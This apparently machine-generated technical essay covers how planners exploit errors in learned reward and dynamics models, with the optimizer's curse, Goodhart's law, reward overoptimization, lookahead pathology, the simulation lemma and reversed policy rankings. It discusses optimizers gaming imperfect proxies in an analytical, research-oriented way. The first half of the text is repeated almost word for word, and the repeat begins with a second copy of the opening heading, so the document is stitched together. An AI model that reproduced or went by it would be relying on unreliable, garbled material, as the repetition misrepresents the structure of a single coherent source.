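# Planning-time optimization against imperfect learned rewards and dynamics models

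## How a planner uses learned models, and why choosing the best score selects for error

In planning-time optimization, a machine searches through many possible courses of action while it is in use. It predicts how each would turn out, scores the predictions and takes the course of action with the highest score. A chess program can do this with the exact rules of chess. A robot pushing a block across a table has no such rules, and neither does a language model choosing which of a hundred draft answers to show the user. Their designers instead supply models learned from data, which are wrong in places. A search that tries enough plans will find some that score well only because the models are wrong about them. Control engineers, statisticians and researchers in AI alignment (the effort to get AI systems to pursue what people want) have all run into this problem and proposed quite different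 ways to limit it.

### The parts of a planner

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the usual terms. At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the probability of each next state depends on the current state and that action. A reward function measures progress on the task, and the agent should maximize its expected total reward. In most real problems, the designers don't know the true probabilities, and often they don't know the true reward either. So they train a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from a state and an action, and a *reward model*, which scores outcomes in place of the true objective. A dynamics model that predicts from images or in a learned representation is called a *world model*, though Zhu notes that the term has many other uses.

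The *planner* is the search procedure that uses these models. A plan is a list of actions, and its length is the *planning horizon*, the number of steps ahead that the planner predicts. To evaluate a plan, the planner feeds the current state and the first action into the dynamics model, gets back a predicted state, feeds that in with the second action, and repeats until the list ends. The reward model scores the predicted outcome. The planner evaluates other plans the same way and returns the one with the highest score. Errors accumulate over the steps. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) gives a bound on how far a plan falls short of the best one, and this bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

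In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026), the robot is given a picture of how the scene should look at the end. An encoder network turns the current camera view and the goal picture into two vectors. Starting from the current vector, a predictor estimates the vector after each action in a candidate sequence. The planner searches for the sequence that minimizes the squared distance between the final predicted vector and the goal vector. The negative of this distance serves as the reward, so nobody has to write a reward function for the task. The score is still learned, because the distance depends on how the encoder learned to represent images.

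Planning with a language model doesn't require a dynamics model, because the plan is a complete answer and that answer is also the outcome. Only the scoring is uncertain. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use the standard kind of reward model for scoring answers, a language model fine-tuned to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

### How planners search

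The simplest method is random sampling, which draws some plans, scores them all, and keeps the best. The distribution the plans are drawn from is called the *base distribution*. *Best-of-N* is random sampling with a language model as the base distribution. It draws N answers to the same question and returns the one with the highest learned reward.

Robot planners more often use the cross-entropy method, which samples plans in rounds. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), which presents a world model that learns from pixels, the planner draws a pool of plans from a bell-shaped distribution, scores each one in the world model, and keeps the "elites", the few with the lowest predicted cost. It then moves the distribution to fit the elites and draws again. With 300 plans a round and 30 rounds, it scores 9,000 plans for a single decision. In the pseudocode in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for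 Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), the planner uses the elites to set both the mean and the spread of the distribution, and returns the final mean, a plan it may never have scored. The method is not guaranteed to find the best plan overall, and it performs worse as the number of action dimensions grows.

A third approach relies on neural networks being differentiable. The planner computes how a slight change to each action would affect the predicted cost, then shifts all the actions a little in the direction that lowers it. One planner in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026) takes five of these gradient steps; the planner that *CriticJEPA* (2026) examines takes up to 90. According to *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026), gradients make finer improvements from fewer samples, but the search can get stuck in local minima, and the gradients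 can be badly behaved when the world model works from images.

These methods differ in how far they can move from the base distribution. Best-of-N always returns a plan sampled from that distribution. The cross-entropy method shifts its sampling distribution every round, so by the thirtieth round it may be drawing plans that the first would almost never have produced. Gradient steps can leave the base distribution altogether. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly selection moves the chosen plan away from the base distribution.

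Most planners for physical systems run in a loop called *model predictive control* (MPC). The controller plans several steps ahead, executes the first action or first few actions, observes the resulting state, and plans again. In *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, a robot plans three model steps ahead and executes one, which it repeats for five robot time steps. An episode has at most 12 replans. Each replan scores 15 rounds of 300 candidate plans, so a full episode can involve 54,000 scored plans.

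Replanning helps a lot with errors that accumulate, because each new observation replaces a predicted state with an observed one. It helps much less with errors that inflate a plan's score, because the next search uses the same models. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* points out that when the planning objective scores only the end of the predicted sequence, a plan can put off a needed correction to later steps, which the planner discards before executing them.

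### Planning at deployment and training a policy

A system can also practise inside a learned model before it has to act, and so learn a *policy*, a rule that maps what it has observed to an action. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this background planning and calls searching at the moment of acting decision-time planning. It lists MuZero and PlaNet, two well-known systems from 2019, as decision-time planners. Which approach works better seems to depend on the implementation. In *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Alver and Precup (2022) found that classical decision-time planning does worse than background planning, but that modern versions can match or beat it when the agent is still learning or has to transfer to a new task.

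Training and planning can both exploit errors in a learned model, but they differ mostly in when this happens. Training produces a fixed policy that engineers can test before anyone relies on it. A deployed planner runs a new search in each situation, so it may choose a plan that nobody has examined.

### The optimizer's curse

If the models are right on average, the errors in predicted value average out to zero for any plan chosen in advance. But when a planner chooses the plan with the highest prediction, that prediction tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* for business decisions, where an analyst ranks projects by estimated value and the firm picks the top one. They called the gap between estimated and actual value disappointment. For a planner, the gap is *optimism*, the plan's predicted value minus the value it delivers when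 executed.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let W be the plan with the highest estimate and B the plan that is truly best. W's estimate is at least as high as B's, and W's true value is at most B's, so W's error (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as B's. The estimates don't affect which plan is B, so B's error averages zero, and W's must average zero or more. W's average error is strictly positive if there is any chance that W and B are different plans.

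If all plans are equally good, the planner picks the one whose score has the largest error. The expected size of that error can be calculated when the errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With two plans, the larger error equals the average of the two plus half the distance between them. The average is zero in expectation and the distance is 2/√π on average, so the chosen plan's expected error is 1/√π, or about 0.56. For N plans, the largest error has the density N·F^(N−1)·f, where f is the density of a single error and F is its cumulative distribution. Integrating to find the mean gives 1.54 for 10 plans, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, and the mean keeps growing slowly as N increases. The unit is the standard deviation of the errors, so if that is 5 points, the best of 1,000 equally good plans will look about 16 points better than it is, on average.

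The optimizer's curse is worst when all plans have the same true value, because only error separates their scores. If one plan is clearly better than the rest, it usually scores highest, and its error averages zero. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three plans with evenly spaced true values and errors of standard deviation one. With a gap of 1 between neighbouring values, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the best plan is chosen 73% of the time. (The original article gave the disappointment as 0.22 because of a faulty simulation.) With a gap of 3, the expected disappointment drops to 0.07.

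Shared errors also weaken the curse. In an example from Smith and Winkler, two equally good options each have an estimate that is too high or too low by the same amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, the winner's estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always agree, it is too high 50% of the time and the average disappointment is zero. *CriticJEPA* notes that a prediction error common to all candidate plans leaves their ranking unchanged, so only differences in error affect the planner's choice. The 9,000 plans in a cross-entropy search resemble one another, especially in the later rounds, and share much of their error. They should therefore produce less optimism than 9,000 independent draws from a fixed pool, at least while the search stays where the model is about equally accurate.

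Gradient search is more easily misled by prediction errors. *CriticJEPA* writes predicted cost as true cost minus optimism. A step that lowers predicted cost may lower true cost, raise optimism, or do both, and the planner cannot distinguish these cases. The effect on the search depends on how steeply the error changes as the actions change. Even if the error is small everywhere, it can vary sharply enough between neighbouring plans to steer the search. *Model exploitation* occurs when a planner chooses a plan because of an error in the dynamics model.

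### How much of a high score is real

Plans do differ in true value, of course, or there would be no point in searching. Let X be a plan's true value and Z the error in its score, independent of each other and both normally distributed, and measure each from its own average. Gao and colleagues derive the expected true value of a plan with a given score:

expected true value = score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

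The fraction is the share of a high score that is real. If true values and errors vary equally, half of it is. If errors have twice the standard deviation of true values, a fifth is. Combining this with the figures for the largest of N draws shows what a wider search buys when X and Z both have standard deviation one:

| Plans drawn | Winner's error if all plans are equally good | Winner's score if plans differ | Real part | Optimism |
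|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

In this setting, the planner gets half the reward it expects, but more search always increases the true reward. The only problem is that the scores exaggerate. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, true reward eventually fell as the learned reward rose, a pattern called *reward overoptimization*. They infer that errors of this well-behaved kind cannot fully explain what happens.

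Smith and Winkler propose shrinking the scores. The planner treats each prediction as a noisy measurement, combines it with a prior belief about how good plans tend to be, and chooses the plan with the highest resulting estimate. If all the scores are equally noisy, shrinking changes how good the planner expects its chosen plan to be, but not which plan it chooses. If some scores are noisier than others, the choice can change too. For example, if true values have mean 0 and variance 1, a score of 3 with error variance 1 shrinks to 1.5, while a score of 2.5 with error variance 0.25 shrinks to 2.0. The planner therefore chooses the second plan, even though its original score was lower.

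This works perfectly if the prior is right. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) add in *Embedded Agency* that the correct Bayesian estimate often takes too much computation, and that it can be trusted only if the prior allows for the true state of affairs. They also doubt that any prior can account for the flaws in a plan that a search has optimized to look good under that prior. This last problem seems to me the most serious for planners, because it gets worse as the search improves.

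## How a planner uses learned models, and why choosing the best score selects for error

Planning-time optimization is search that a machine carries out while it is in use. The machine considers many possible plans, predicts how each would turn out, scores the predictions and acts on the plan with the highest score. A chess program can do this with the exact rules of chess. A robot pushing a block across a table has no such rules, and neither does a language model choosing which of a hundred draft answers to show the user, so their designers supply models learned from data. Learned models are wrong in places, and a search that tries enough plans will find some that score well only because of those errors. Control engineers, statisticians and researchers in AI alignment (the effort to get AI systems to pursue what people want) have all encountered this problem and have proposed quite different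 ways to limit it.

### The parts of a planner

Zhu (2026) defines the usual terms in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. At each time step the agent takes an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends on the current state and that action. A reward function measures progress on the task, and the agent's goal is to maximize the expected total reward. In most real problems the designers don't know the true probabilities, and often they don't know the true reward either. So they train a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from a state and an action, and a *reward model*, which scores outcomes in place of the true objective. A dynamics model that predicts from images, or in a learned representation, is called a *world model*, though Zhu notes that people also use the term for many other things.

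The *planner* is a search procedure that uses these models to choose a plan, which is a list of actions. The length of the list is the *planning horizon*, the number of steps ahead that the planner predicts. To evaluate a plan, the planner feeds the current state and the first action into the dynamics model, which returns a predicted state. It then feeds in that state with the second action, and continues to the end of the list. The reward model scores the predicted outcome. The planner evaluates other plans the same way and returns the one with the highest score. Errors accumulate over the steps. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) gives a bound on how far a plan falls short of the best one, and this bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

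In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026), the robot's goal is an image of the desired final scene. An encoder network turns the current camera image and the goal image into vectors. Starting from the current vector, a predictor estimates the vector that would result from a candidate sequence of actions. The planner searches for the sequence whose final predicted vector has the smallest squared distance to the goal vector. The negative of this distance serves as the reward, so nobody has to write a reward function for the task. The score is still learned, because the distance depends on how the encoder learned to represent images.

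Planning with a language model doesn't require a dynamics model, because each plan is a complete answer and that answer is also the outcome. Only the scoring is uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the standard kind of reward model for this scoring, a language model fine-tuned to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

### How planners search

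The simplest method is random sampling, in which the planner draws some plans, scores them all, and keeps the best. The distribution it draws from is the *base distribution*. *Best-of-N* is random sampling with a language model as the base distribution. It draws N answers to the same question and returns the one with the highest learned reward.

Robot planners often use the cross-entropy method, which samples plans in rounds. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), which presents a world model that learns from pixels, the planner draws a pool of plans from a bell-shaped distribution, scores each one in the world model, and keeps the few with the lowest predicted cost, the "elites". It then fits the distribution to the elites and draws again. With 300 plans a round and 30 rounds, it scores 9,000 plans for a single decision. The pseudocode in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based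 Planning* (2025) computes both the mean and the spread of the distribution from the elites and returns the final mean, a plan the planner may never have scored. The method isn't guaranteed to find the best plan overall, and it performs worse as the number of action dimensions grows.

Because a neural network is differentiable, a planner using gradient search can compute how a slight change to each action would affect the predicted cost, then shift all the actions a little in the direction that lowers it. One planner in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026) takes five such steps, and the planner that *CriticJEPA* (2026) examines takes up to 90. According to *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026), gradients make finer improvements from fewer samples, but the search can get stuck in local minima, and the gradients can be badly behaved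 when the world model works from images.

These methods differ in how far they can move from the base distribution. Best-of-N returns only plans sampled from it. The cross-entropy method updates its sampling distribution every round, so by the thirtieth round it may be sampling plans that would almost never have appeared in the first. Gradient steps can leave the starting distribution altogether. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly selection moves the chosen plan away from the base distribution.

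Planners for physical systems commonly run in a loop called *model predictive control* (MPC). The controller plans several steps ahead, executes the first action or first few actions, observes the resulting state, and plans again. One robot in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* plans three model steps ahead and executes one, which lasts five of the robot's time steps. It replans at most 12 times per episode and scores 15 rounds of 300 candidate plans each time, for a total of up to 54,000 scored plans per episode.

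Replanning helps a lot with errors that accumulate, since each observation replaces a prediction with a measurement. It helps much less with errors that the search favors because they improve a plan's score, since the next search uses the same models. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* points out another problem with replanning. When the cost depends only on the end of the predicted sequence, a plan can postpone a needed correction to its later steps, and the loop discards those steps before executing them.

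### Planning at deployment and training a policy

Instead of searching each time it must act, a system can also practise inside a learned model beforehand to learn a *policy*, a rule that maps what it has observed to an action. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the search at the moment of acting decision-time planning and the practice background planning, and lists MuZero and PlaNet, two systems from 2019, among the decision-time planners. Which works better seems to depend on the implementation. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) found that classical decision-time planning does worse than background planning, while modern versions can match or beat it when the agent is still learning or has to transfer to a new task.

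Training and planning can both exploit errors in a learned model, and they differ mostly in when this happens. Training produces a fixed policy that engineers can test before anyone relies on it. A deployed planner runs a new search in every new situation, so it may choose a plan that nobody has examined.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the models are right on average, so that the errors in predicted value average zero for any plan chosen in advance. If a planner instead chooses the plan with the highest predicted value, that plan's error no longer averages zero. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst recommends the alternative with the highest estimated value. They called the gap between estimated and actual value disappointment. For a planner, this gap is *optimism*, the plan's predicted value minus the value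 it delivers when executed.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let W be the plan with the highest estimate and B the plan that is truly best. By definition, W's estimate is at least as high as B's, and its true value is no higher than B's. W's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as B's. Which plan is B does not depend on the estimates, so B's error averages zero and W's must average zero or more. W's average error is strictly positive if there is any chance that W and B are different plans.

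Suppose all plans are equally good and their errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The best-scoring plan is then the one with the largest error. With two plans, the larger error equals the average of the two errors plus half the distance between them. The average is zero in expectation and the distance is 2/√π on average, so the best-scoring plan's expected error is 1/√π, or about 0.56. For N plans, the largest error has the density N·F^(N−1)·f, where f is the density of a single error and F is its cumulative distribution. Integrating gives an expected largest error of 1.54 for 10 plans, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, and it keeps growing slowly as N increases. These values are in standard deviations of the errors, so if the standard deviation is 5 points, the best-scoring of 1,000 equally good plans will look about 16 points better than it is, on average.

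The curse is worst when all plans have the same true value, because only error separates their scores. If one plan is clearly better than the rest, it is usually chosen, and its error averages zero. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three plans with evenly spaced true values and errors of standard deviation one. With a gap of 1 between neighbours, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the original article had 0.22, from a faulty simulation), and the planner chooses the best plan 73% of the time. With a gap of 3, the expected disappointment drops to 0.07.

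Shared errors also weaken the curse. In an example from Smith and Winkler, two equally good options each have an estimate that is too high or too low by the same amount, with even odds. The winner's estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time if they always agree, in which case the average disappointment is zero. *CriticJEPA* notes that a prediction error common to all of a planner's candidates leaves their ranking unchanged, so only differences in error matter. The 9,000 plans of a cross-entropy search resemble one another, especially in the later rounds, and probably share much of their error, so they should produce less optimism than 9,000 plans with independent errors, at least while the search stays where the model is about equally accurate.

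Gradient search is more sensitive to model error. *CriticJEPA* writes predicted cost as true cost minus optimism. A step can therefore lower predicted cost by lowering true cost, raising optimism, or both, and the planner can't distinguish these cases. The effect depends on how steeply the error changes as the actions change, so even very small errors can steer the search if they vary sharply between neighbouring plans. *Model exploitation* is when a planner chooses a plan because of an error in the dynamics model.

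### How much of a high score is real

Plans do differ in true value, of course, or there would be no point in searching. Let X be a plan's true value and Z the error in its score, independent of each other and both normally distributed, and measure each from its own average. Gao and colleagues derive the expected true value of a plan with a given score:

expected true value = score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

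The fraction is the share of a high score that is real. If true values and errors vary equally, half of it is. If errors have twice the standard deviation of true values, a fifth is. Combining this with the figures for the largest of N draws shows what a wider search buys when X and Z both have standard deviation one:

| Plans drawn | Winner's error if all plans are equally good | Winner's score if plans differ | Real part | Optimism |
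|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

In this setting, the planner gets half the reward it expects, but more search always increases the true reward. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, true reward eventually fell as the learned reward rose, a pattern called *reward overoptimization*. They infer that the kind of error assumed here cannot be the full explanation.

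As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose shrinking the scores. The planner treats each prediction as a noisy measurement, combines it with a prior belief about how good plans tend to be, and chooses the plan with the highest resulting estimate. If all scores are equally noisy, shrinking changes the estimates but not the planner's choice. If some are noisier than others, the choice can change. For example, if true values have mean 0 and variance 1, a plan that scores 3 with error variance 1 shrinks to 1.5. A plan that scores 2.5 with error variance 0.25 shrinks to 2.0, so the planner chooses it instead.

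This works if the prior is right. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions would come from. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) add in *Embedded Agency* that the correct Bayesian estimate often takes too much computation, and that it can be trusted only if the prior includes the true state of affairs among its possibilities. They also doubt that a prior can account for the flaws in a plan that a search has optimized to score well under the same prior. This last problem is probably the most serious for planners, because it gets worse as the search improves.

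### Goodhart's law

Economists found the same problem in policy. Writing about British monetary management in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this happens. In the *regressional* variant, selecting for a proxy also selects for the noise in it, which is the optimizer's curse. In the *extremal* variant, selection reaches a region where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. For example, a reward model that learned to prefer longer answers, because they were better in its training data, will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. In the *causal* variant, the optimizer changes a proxy that is correlated with the goal but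 doesn't cause it, like someone carrying an umbrella to make it rain (an example from Demski and Garrabrant). In the *adversarial* variant, another agent with its own goals manipulates the proxy.

### When more search does harm

Whether harder search only produces results that fall short of their predicted scores or makes the real outcome worse depends a good deal on how often the models make very large errors. Under a light-tailed distribution such as the normal, large errors become rare extremely fast. Fewer than 1% of the errors beyond four standard deviations are also beyond five. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, they become rare slowly. With one typical power law, about one in six of the errors past any given size is more than twice that size.

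*When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains why this matters by considering how a plan is most likely to get a very high score. If true value and error are both normally distributed, an extreme amount of either is so improbable that a very high score most likely combines a fair amount of each, and a higher score still means a better plan. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, a very high score most likely comes from an enormous error on an ordinary plan. As the planner searches harder, the true value of the winning plan then rises at first but later falls back to that of a plan drawn at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the result to language model training, where heavy-tailed reward error allows policies that get very high reward but are no more useful than the base model.

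*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes how true value changes as a planner selects options more strictly by score. When true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow an exponential distribution, true value rises to a plateau. With power-law errors, it rises and then falls to the average without selection. For that case, the paper gives a rough rule for when to stop. If score and true value have a correlation of 0.9, the planner should select no more strictly than the top 49% of options, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. This rule should not be applied too broadly, because the decline can start much later when true values also have long tails. In one of the paper's examples, it starts only at about the best option in four million.

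A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that falling back to average only returns everyone to where they started, and that a company could take the theorem as reassurance. The reply was that a language model that ends up no better than its base model has lost whatever alignment training was supposed to add, and that independent errors cannot make the result worse than that. The result can be worse than average only if the error depends on how good the plan is.

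El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case. True values are at most zero and have no lower bound. Every plan's error has mean zero and the same variance, but worse plans have heavier-tailed errors. As selection pressure increases, the expected true value of the selected plan falls without limit. Checking the mean and variance of the error at every level of quality would not reveal the problem.

A counterexample in the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* shows that dependence between a plan's error and its true value can stop longer searches from finding better plans, even when every error is light-tailed. Let true values be standard normal. Suppose the model scores plans whose true values lie between −1 and 1 with normal errors of standard deviation 2, and scores all other plans perfectly. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling plans with large errors, and the winner's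 true value levels off at about 1 however long the planner searches. If the model had been equally inaccurate about every plan, the winner's true value would have averaged a fifth of its score and kept rising with more search, so making the model more accurate about the best plans removed the benefit of searching longer.

Learned models are likely to have errors that depend on the plan, because their training data come mostly from ordinary plans and an extensive search leads to unusual ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a small simulation in which the error comes from a feedback loop. A recommender system picks content for a user whose taste drifts toward whatever they have already seen, and the measure used to choose among recommenders underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the setting with the highest measured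 score, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while the best setting had a true value of 56,539.

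## How looking further ahead magnifies errors in a dynamics model

A planner can search harder by scoring more plans or by predicting each plan's outcome further ahead. Longer predictions reveal consequences that shorter ones miss, but they also give errors more steps to accumulate. Researchers found a version of this trade-off in game-playing programs around 1980.

### Games in which deeper search makes worse moves

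A chess program usually can't search to the end of the game, so it looks a fixed number of moves ahead and uses an *evaluation function* to estimate how good each resulting position is. It then works backwards using minimax, which takes the highest value among the possible moves at the program's turns and the lowest at the opponent's. The program has the exact rules, so the evaluation function is the only source of error. Almost everyone believed that deeper search would improve the program's decisions.

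According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Don Beal analyzed a simple mathematical model of minimax in 1980 and was surprised to find that the values it passed up the tree were somewhat less trustworthy than the evaluation function's direct estimates. Nau (1980) independently described, in *Pathology on Game Trees*, an infinite class of games in which deeper search makes decisions more and more random.

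In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) then found the effect in a game that Judea Pearl had devised for another purpose. Each square of a board holds a 1 with probability 0.38 and a 0 otherwise. The players take turns dividing the board in half and discarding one half, until one square remains. The player who moved last wins if that square holds a 1 and loses if it holds a 0. The evaluation function counts the remaining 1s. Nau calculated how often a program finds the right move when only one of its two moves wins, so a random guess would be right half the time.

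For comparison, he built an "incremental" game with the same board, moves and evaluation function, but filled the squares differently. Every branch of the game tree gets a +1 or a −1 at random, and a square gets a 1 if the numbers along the path to it add up to more than zero. Neighbouring positions share most of their path, so they tend to be about equally strong. With 14 moves left, the program chose correctly this often:

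| Moves searched | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 54.2% | 97.3% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

In Pearl's game, a program that looks 12 moves ahead is practically guessing. Counting 1s becomes much more reliable near the end of the game, where a one-move search is right 95% of the time with three moves left, so poor late evaluation can't be the reason. Pearl's game differs from the incremental game in that a position's strength is unrelated to that of its neighbours. Minimax treats estimates as exact and picks the highest or lowest at every level, so it also selects for errors, much as a planner picks the plan with the most inflated score. Nau suspects that chess is closer to the incremental game, since one move changes the board only a little and strong positions mostly lead to strong positions.

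According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found that lookahead pathology is strongest when each position offers many moves, when nearby positions differ widely in value, and when the evaluation function has few distinct values. The effect isn't widespread in real games, but Nau and colleagues did find it in some sub-games of chess and some variants of the board game Kalah. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) uses a minimax model with real-valued positions and finds that modelling the evaluation error appropriately is enough to remove the effect.

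### The simulation lemma

With a learned dynamics model, the predicted steps can be wrong as well as the scores at the end. The *simulation lemma* bounds how much errors in the predicted steps can change the value of a policy. It uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the total is at most 1/(1−γ). This bound is the *effective horizon*, a planning horizon with a gradual cutoff. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

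Let ε_R be the largest error in the model's reward for any step. Let δ be its largest error in the next-state probabilities, measured by *total variation*, the most by which the model and reality can disagree about the probability of any set of next states. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, reproduce the standard result, which in this notation is:

difference in a policy's value ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γδ/(1−γ)²

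The proof breaks the value difference at one state into three parts. The first is the error in the immediate reward, which is at most ε_R. The second comes from averaging future value over the wrong distribution of next states, and is at most γδ/(1−γ) because future value lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The third is the value difference at the next state, multiplied by γ. Adding up the first two errors over all steps, discounted by γ at each step, multiplies them by 1/(1−γ).

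Reward errors therefore grow in proportion to the effective horizon h, and dynamics errors grow with its square. A longer horizon has more steps at which a prediction can go wrong, and each wrong step can affect more of the reward that follows. For δ = 0.01 and exact rewards, the limit is 0.9 out of a possible 10 when h is 10, but 99 out of 100 when h is 100, which guarantees almost nothing. Lobel and Parr's tighter version divides the dynamics term by 1 + (h−1)δ, which lowers the two limits to 0.83 and 50. Both versions describe the worst case, and real errors can grow much more slowly, for instance when feedback steers a system back toward its planned path.

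The less accurate the model, the less far ahead it makes sense to plan. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that when a model comes from limited data, planning with a shorter horizon than the true one can produce a better policy. They explain that if the discount factor γ is zero, the best policy takes the highest immediate reward, whatever the dynamics. As γ rises, more policies could be the best one, depending on the dynamics, and the planner must choose among them using the same data, which worsens the optimizer's curse. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets the horizon separately for each state, using a learned estimate of how much model error accumulates around it.

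### Reversed rankings

A planner can choose well with inaccurate values as long as it ranks the options correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies when a wrong dynamics model also gives a wrong ranking. It calls a learned model and the real dynamics exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π is better in reality and π′ is better in the model. This definition doesn't involve a planner. A planner exploits the model only if its search also chooses the wrong policy.

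The main theorem shows that a learned model must reverse the order of at least one pair of policies unless it ranks every pair correctly, so it cannot be wrong only about ties. This holds on any set that contains some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are sufficiently close to that policy's, except in trivial cases where all policies have the same value. It holds even if the planner considers only nearly deterministic policies, or only policies within some fixed margin of the best.

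Skalse and colleagues had proved the matching result for reward models in 2022, but their proof doesn't work for dynamics models. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards in each situation, weighted by how often the policy gets there. Those weights don't depend on the reward function, so value is linear in the reward, but they depend nonlinearly on the dynamics. Reward functions can also be negated, scaled and added freely, while transition probabilities must stay nonnegative and sum to one.

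The new proof instead varies the policy. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities. If a small change to some policy raises its value in reality but lowers it in the model, or the reverse, the policies just to either side form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in a small region of policies, the agreement extends to all policies because the values are ratios of polynomials, and the two rankings are identical.

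The theorem doesn't make a reversal inevitable when the set of policies is finite, as it is when a planner compares a fixed list of candidates. For reward models, Skalse and colleagues showed that under mild conditions one can always find a reward function that ranks a finite set differently from the true reward without reversing any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that dynamics models have no such guarantee, but its counterexample involves no reversals. It has two states and three policies, which earn the reward in both states, in only one state, and in neither. Every possible dynamics model ranks these policies correctly, so there is no model that ranks them differently without reversing a pair.

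### The safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also considers a tolerance ε. A reversal exceeds the tolerance if reality prefers π by more than ε and the model prefers π′ by more than ε. If rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, no such reversal can occur while the effective horizon is at most

H = ((1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

To derive H, let B be Lobel and Parr's upper bound on the model's error in any policy's value. The reversal requires the model's errors on the two policies to total more than 2ε. They total at most 2B, so the reversal can't happen if B is at most ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives H.

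With ε = 1, the reward from one perfect step, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. Planning about ten times as far then requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. A fixed tolerance becomes stricter relative to the total reward as the horizon grows, however. If the tolerance is instead a tenth of the maximum total reward, the same bound gives a safe horizon of 1 + 1/(9δ), which grows much faster as the model improves:

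| Model error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance a tenth of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |

The formula can't be improved without further assumptions, as a simple example shows. A machine earns a reward of 1 per step while it runs and nothing once it breaks. Action A is actually safe and action B breaks the machine with probability δ at each step, but the learned model swaps the two. With δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 11, always choosing A is worth 11 and always choosing B is worth 10. A planner using the model therefore chooses B and loses exactly 1.

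The argument guarantees only that a planner's loss compared with the best policy is at most 2B, or 2ε at the edge of the safe horizon. Staying within that horizon doesn't limit the loss to ε, because the definition permits a large real difference between two policies when the model predicts only a small one, and a planner acts on small predicted differences too.

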